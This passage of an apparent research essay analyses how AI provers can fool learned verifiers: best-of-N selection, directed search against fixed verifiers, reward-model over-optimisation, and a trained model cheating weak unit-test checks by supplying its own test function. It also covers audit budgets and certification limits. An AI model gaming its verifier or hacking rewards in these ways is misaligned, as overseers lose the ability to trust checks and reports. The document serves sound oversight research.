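The stress test had one run per question, so it contains no information about a second attempt on the same question. Very different situations would have produced the same 12 successes:

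- Haiku might have a 6.1% chance of being fooled on every question. Twenty attempts per question would then succeed on about 71% of the questions.
- It might have a 30% chance on 40 of the questions and none on the other 158. Twenty attempts would succeed on nearly all of the 40, which is 20% of the total.
- It might always accept the wrong answer on 12 questions and never on the rest. Twenty attempts would succeed on the same 12 questions as one attempt, or 6.1%.

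If the rate varies between questions but the attempts on each question are independent, the formula with the average rate always overstates the share of questions on which the prover succeeds. This overestimate is not a safe upper bound if the prover can choose its claim, because a prover that knows which 12 questions always work needs only one attempt.

Feedback can have the opposite effect. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a version of this dialogue in which a rejected prover may try again, up to six times in one configuration, and receives a short summary of its earlier failures before each new attempt. The summary should help an honest prover repair a weak explanation, but a dishonest one could use it to avoid the objection that led to its last rejection. Its success rate might then rise with every attempt, and the formula would understate the danger.

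Researchers have to run each question more than once to measure how much the outcome depends on the question. A second run would distinguish the extreme cases. If every question had a 6.1% chance of fooling Haiku on each run, an average of fewer than one of the 198 questions would fool it both times, compared with 12 if the outcome depended only on the question.

With n runs of a question and c successes, we can estimate the chance of at least one success in k fresh attempts without assuming that all questions are equally hard. It is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain a success:

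1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, two successes in 20 runs give an estimate of 45% for five attempts. The average over all questions then replaces the formula with a single p. Twenty runs of each of the 198 questions would take 3,960 dialogues, which is affordable for models of this size.

Attempts with feedback need a separate test, in which half of the provers receive the summary and half start afresh. Comparing success rates from one attempt to the next isn't enough, because the easiest questions drop out first and the rate usually falls even without feedback.

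### Choosing the best of N drafts

A prover that has a copy of the verifier, or can see its scores, can test drafts without submitting the failures. In best-of-N selection, it writes N drafts, scores them all and submits only the one with the highest score. A cap on submissions therefore doesn't limit how many drafts it can try.

Researchers measure how far this selection moves the prover's output from its usual distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the selected drafts, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-N it is at most

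ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Each draft has a rank u, the fraction of the prover's possible drafts that score lower. For a single random draft, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of N it has density N × u^(N−1). Under that density, E[ln u] = −1/N, so the average logarithm of the density is ln N + (N − 1) × E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N. This result is exact if no two drafts tie, and ties can only lower it.

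The divergence grows very slowly with the number of drafts, from 5.9 for a thousand to 10.0 for 60,000 and only 26.7 for 2^40. The same density shows that selection can make any kind of argument at most N times as frequent. If the prover writes a certain fatal phrase in one draft out of a billion, the probability that a thousand drafts contain it is at most one in a million. Training and directed search have no such limit, since they can make a rare phrase common.

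### Over-optimisation curves since 2022

Selection also helps an honest user, as long as the score tracks quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where it stops helping. They studied reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to score individual answers. In place of human judgement, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the true score and to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons, then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the true score changed.

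The true score first rose and then fell, although the score from the small model kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the true score:

- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the damage from over-optimisation. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the score peaks at 100 drafts, the gain is gone at about five million.

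Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000. They also compared provers with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one peaked at almost the same divergence and exploited the reward model to about the same extent. This is mildly reassuring about stronger provers, but the two sizes differ only by a factor of five. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same effect, so a safe limit on divergence for one attack method does not carry over to another.

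In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without an explicit verifier that an attacker could query.

Neither study gave a law for the amount of data behind the verifier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, no method can raise the average quality by more than

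σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. To test this, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best true score at any N grew in line with √(ln M), with an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of about 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to ln M fitted about equally well.

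For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the two terms in the minimum are equal when N is about 5pM. The number of drafts that can still improve quality therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. A reward model would need at least 200 billion comparisons for quality to keep improving up to 2^40 drafts. The bound applies to average quality, so it does not limit the verifier's error on a single claim.

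Purely random verifier errors would only make selection less effective. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true quality plus independent normal noise, a higher score still means a higher expected quality. The fall in their curves therefore requires other kinds of error, such as features of bad answers that reliably earn high scores.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, looked for such errors in current language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each programming problem, judges scored them without running the code, and unit tests provided the true reward. For 60 problems, they compared the solution that the judge ranked highest with the best one available. With Haiku as judge, the chosen solution earned 84% of the best available reward when there were two solutions to choose from, but only 73% when there were 32. With the larger Claude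 Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance. These percentages can fall even while the true reward of the chosen solution rises, so a drop means that the judge missed more of the available reward, but not necessarily that its choices got worse.

More worryingly, when Reddy M and Karmakar picked the one of 32 honest drafts that Haiku overrated most, its score exceeded the true reward by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 13% of the problems where the drafts differed in quality, at least one draft scored 0.8 or more although its true reward was 0.2 or less. Direct attempts to produce deception worked much worse. A model told to write subtly wrong code wrote mostly correct code, and another that saw the judge's score after each of four revisions ended with a lower score than it started with. An attacker may therefore be able to fool the judge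 without being skilled at deception, if it has many drafts and can tell which of them are wrong.

### Directed search

Best-of-N draws every draft from the same distribution, whereas a directed search repeatedly modifies the draft that the verifier has scored highest so far.

Reddy M and Karmakar compared how well three verifiers withstand such a search. Each of the 40 tasks has a hidden program of four instructions, written in a language with six instructions, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate's true reward is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the same output as the hidden program. The sound verifier computes this reward by running the candidate. The fixed verifier is trained on 1,000 random programs with known rewards, and predicts the reward from the candidate's length and the instructions and pairs of instructions it contains. The corrected verifier starts out the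 same, but every 25 steps the researchers run 25 programs that the search has visited and retrain the verifier on the results.

The search makes 16 random changes to the current program at each step and moves to the one with the highest score. After 250 steps it had produced the following results:

| Verifier | True reward | Score minus true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.869 | 0 |
| Fixed | 0.178 | +0.037 |
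| Corrected every 25 steps | 0.297 | −0.101 |

Against the fixed verifier, the search reached its highest true reward within about 15 steps (240 candidates), and the remaining 235 steps did not improve it. Against the corrected verifier, the true reward was still rising at the end. The corrections took 250 true checks per run.

The result is less dramatic than it looks. The fixed verifier overrated the final program by only 0.037, so it failed mainly by not steering the search toward other programs. The language also has only about 46,000 candidate programs, few enough to run them all.

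In a larger replication with ten instructions, about 10^10 possible programs and 100 tasks, the fixed verifier overrated the results of directed search by about 0.27, a much more serious error, and corrections reduced this to between 0 and 0.04. But the test comparing true rewards for directed search failed, because the search achieved 0.207 against the corrected verifier and 0.211 against the fixed one. Reddy M and Karmakar found that the search had stopped moving because it kept comparing new candidates with a score from before the first correction. When they updated that score, the reward against the corrected verifier rose to 0.282. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the failed test. In a planned test, a search that deliberately moved to uncorrected regions after each correction achieved 0.279 against the corrected verifier and 0.206 against the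 fixed one.

People who use search for honest purposes have the same problem. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that widening a search guided by noisy scores can make a model's answers worse. The paper's method accepts a proposed reasoning step with a probability that rises with its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. On average, this method gave more accurate answers than searches that kept only the top candidates.

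### Spending a small budget of strong checks

Corrections need true checks, which are expensive in most applications. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a developer should use a limited number of true checks during training. In the main experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters learns to solve programming problems. A weak check accepts any solution that passes its tests, but the model can cheat by supplying its own test function. A strong check runs the real tests. Each run contains 10,240 solutions, so the model makes thousands of attempts against the weak check.

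The training method samples 16 solutions to each problem and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above the group's average. A solution earns 3.5 if it passes the weak check and 0.5 if it fails. Suppose four solutions in a group pass by cheating and the other twelve fail. The average reward is 1.25, so each cheating solution earns 2.25 more than the average and training reinforces it.

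If the strong check catches all four cheating attempts and they receive 0.5 like any other failure, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If they receive −2.5 instead, the average reward is −0.25 and each cheating attempt scores 2.25 below it, so training pushes the model away from cheating as strongly as it previously pushed the model towards it.

The choice of which groups to check matters as much as the penalty. The method divides a solution's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a cheating solution gets a boost of 3.75 if it is the only one in its group to pass, but only 0.56 if twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passing solutions first.

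With a budget of strong checks equal to a third of the passing solutions, this targeted order reduced cheating from about a quarter of all solutions to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When groups were checked in random order with the same penalty, cheating ended at 36% to 52%, and without any strong checks it reached 53%. The targeted order also used about half as many checks as the random order, because its budget shrank as fewer cheating solutions passed.

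A budget of 20% was enough, but 10% was too small, and two runs at 10% ended with cheating at 40% and 45%. A heavier penalty at 10% worked for a while, but cheating later returned. Multiplying the corrections by about three worked at 10%, though only in a single run. Li and colleagues also used a fixed set of problems and the model's starting weights to calculate whether the combined updates would push towards or away from cheating. The direction matched the outcome in 33 of 39 runs. They had predicted the outcome in advance for only 16 of the 39, and 13 of those predictions held. A developer may therefore be able to find out with little compute whether a budget is too small.

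Reddy M and Karmakar succeeded with a 10% budget in their own training experiment. Against a fixed reward model, a language model's true reward peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, while the score from the reward model kept rising. When they ran the real tests on 10% of the solutions and retrained the reward model on the results every 25 steps, the true reward ended at 0.397, compared with 0.460 when they tested every solution. This is one run with a deliberately crude reward model, but it points to a plausible advantage of retraining, since each check changes the scores of all similar solutions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a check changed only the rewards in its own group.

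When the corrections came from a language model instead of real tests, the true reward ended at only 0.288. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the strong check is reliable, and warn that training would push the model towards any blind spots it had, making the strong check another fixed verifier for the model to exploit.

### What testing can certify

A prover with success rate p fails all of N independent trials with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ ln(20)/N, so if a prover fails every trial, its success rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. If one trial succeeds, the limit rises to about 4.7/N. Even if Haiku had rejected all 198 wrong answers, the limit would still have been about 1.5%.

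Certifying an error of 2^−40 requires about three trillion failed trials. At 2 × 10^15 operations per argument, they would take about 6.6 × 10^27 operations, or 13 times the training compute of Grok 4. Each trial also needs a claim that somebody knows to be false.

Repeating the same questions doesn't solve this problem. If the outcomes of two runs on the same question have correlation r, then m runs give about as much information about the average rate as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) different questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 runs are equivalent to about two questions, and the 3,960 dialogues described above are equivalent to fewer than 400.

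The bound also applies only to the method of attack used in the trials. A prover that submits independent drafts may fail a million times against a verifier that a directed search would defeat after a few hundred steps. Extrapolation can extend the evidence for one method, as when Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of 60,000 drafts from data on 1,000. But they extrapolated by a factor of 60, and going from a million trials to 2^40 requires a factor of about a million.

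### Why repeated checks multiply in a proof system

Interactive proofs reach an error of 2^−40 with very little work because the error falls geometrically with the number of rounds. If a false claim passes each round with probability at most q, whatever happened in earlier rounds, it passes all T rounds with probability at most q^T. For q = 1/2, 40 rounds are enough.

A standard example is checking whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier draws a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less computation than multiplying A and B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a person who carries out this check and makes a mistake in slightly under 1% of the rounds. The bound on the chance that a wrong C passes a round rises only from 0.5 to about 0.504. The chance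 that it passes five rounds is at most 3.3%, and at the same reliability the bound for 40 rounds would be about 2^−39.5.

The mistakes do more harm to true claims. The calculation also assumes that the honest prover gives an inadequate answer in 1% of rounds, and a single failure on either side can lead to rejection. The guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims is 91% after five rounds but would be only about 48% after 40. These reliability figures are assumed, not measured in people.

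The same method may not work for a learned verifier, because its errors on repeated reviews of a claim may not be independent. If Haiku's 6.1% error rate applied independently to each review, a false claim would pass ten reviews with probability below 2^−40. But if a blind spot makes Haiku accept the same 1% of false claims every time, its average error never falls below 1%, however many reviews there are.

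In the matrix check, the random vector decides how the verifier tests the claim, and every wrong matrix fails for at least half of the possible vectors. Running a language model again with different random choices changes its wording and perhaps its questions, but the model still has the same weights and the same gaps in its knowledge. The theorem in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires the bound for each round to hold after every possible dialogue, and an average over many questions is not evidence for that. Sedoc and colleagues likewise state that the q^T guarantee does not transfer to language models with frozen weights.

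On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its correct ones. If further reviews had the same acceptance rates, requiring a claim to pass several reviews would favour false claims even more.

A developer can look for blind spots by having the verifier review each accepted false claim again in a new dialogue. If about 6% of the claims pass a second time, the errors are close to independent across reviews, and more reviews will help. If most of them pass, the errors depend on the particular claims, and more reviews by the same verifier will catch few of them. Repeating the review once for each of the 12 false claims that Haiku accepted would be enough to distinguish these two cases.
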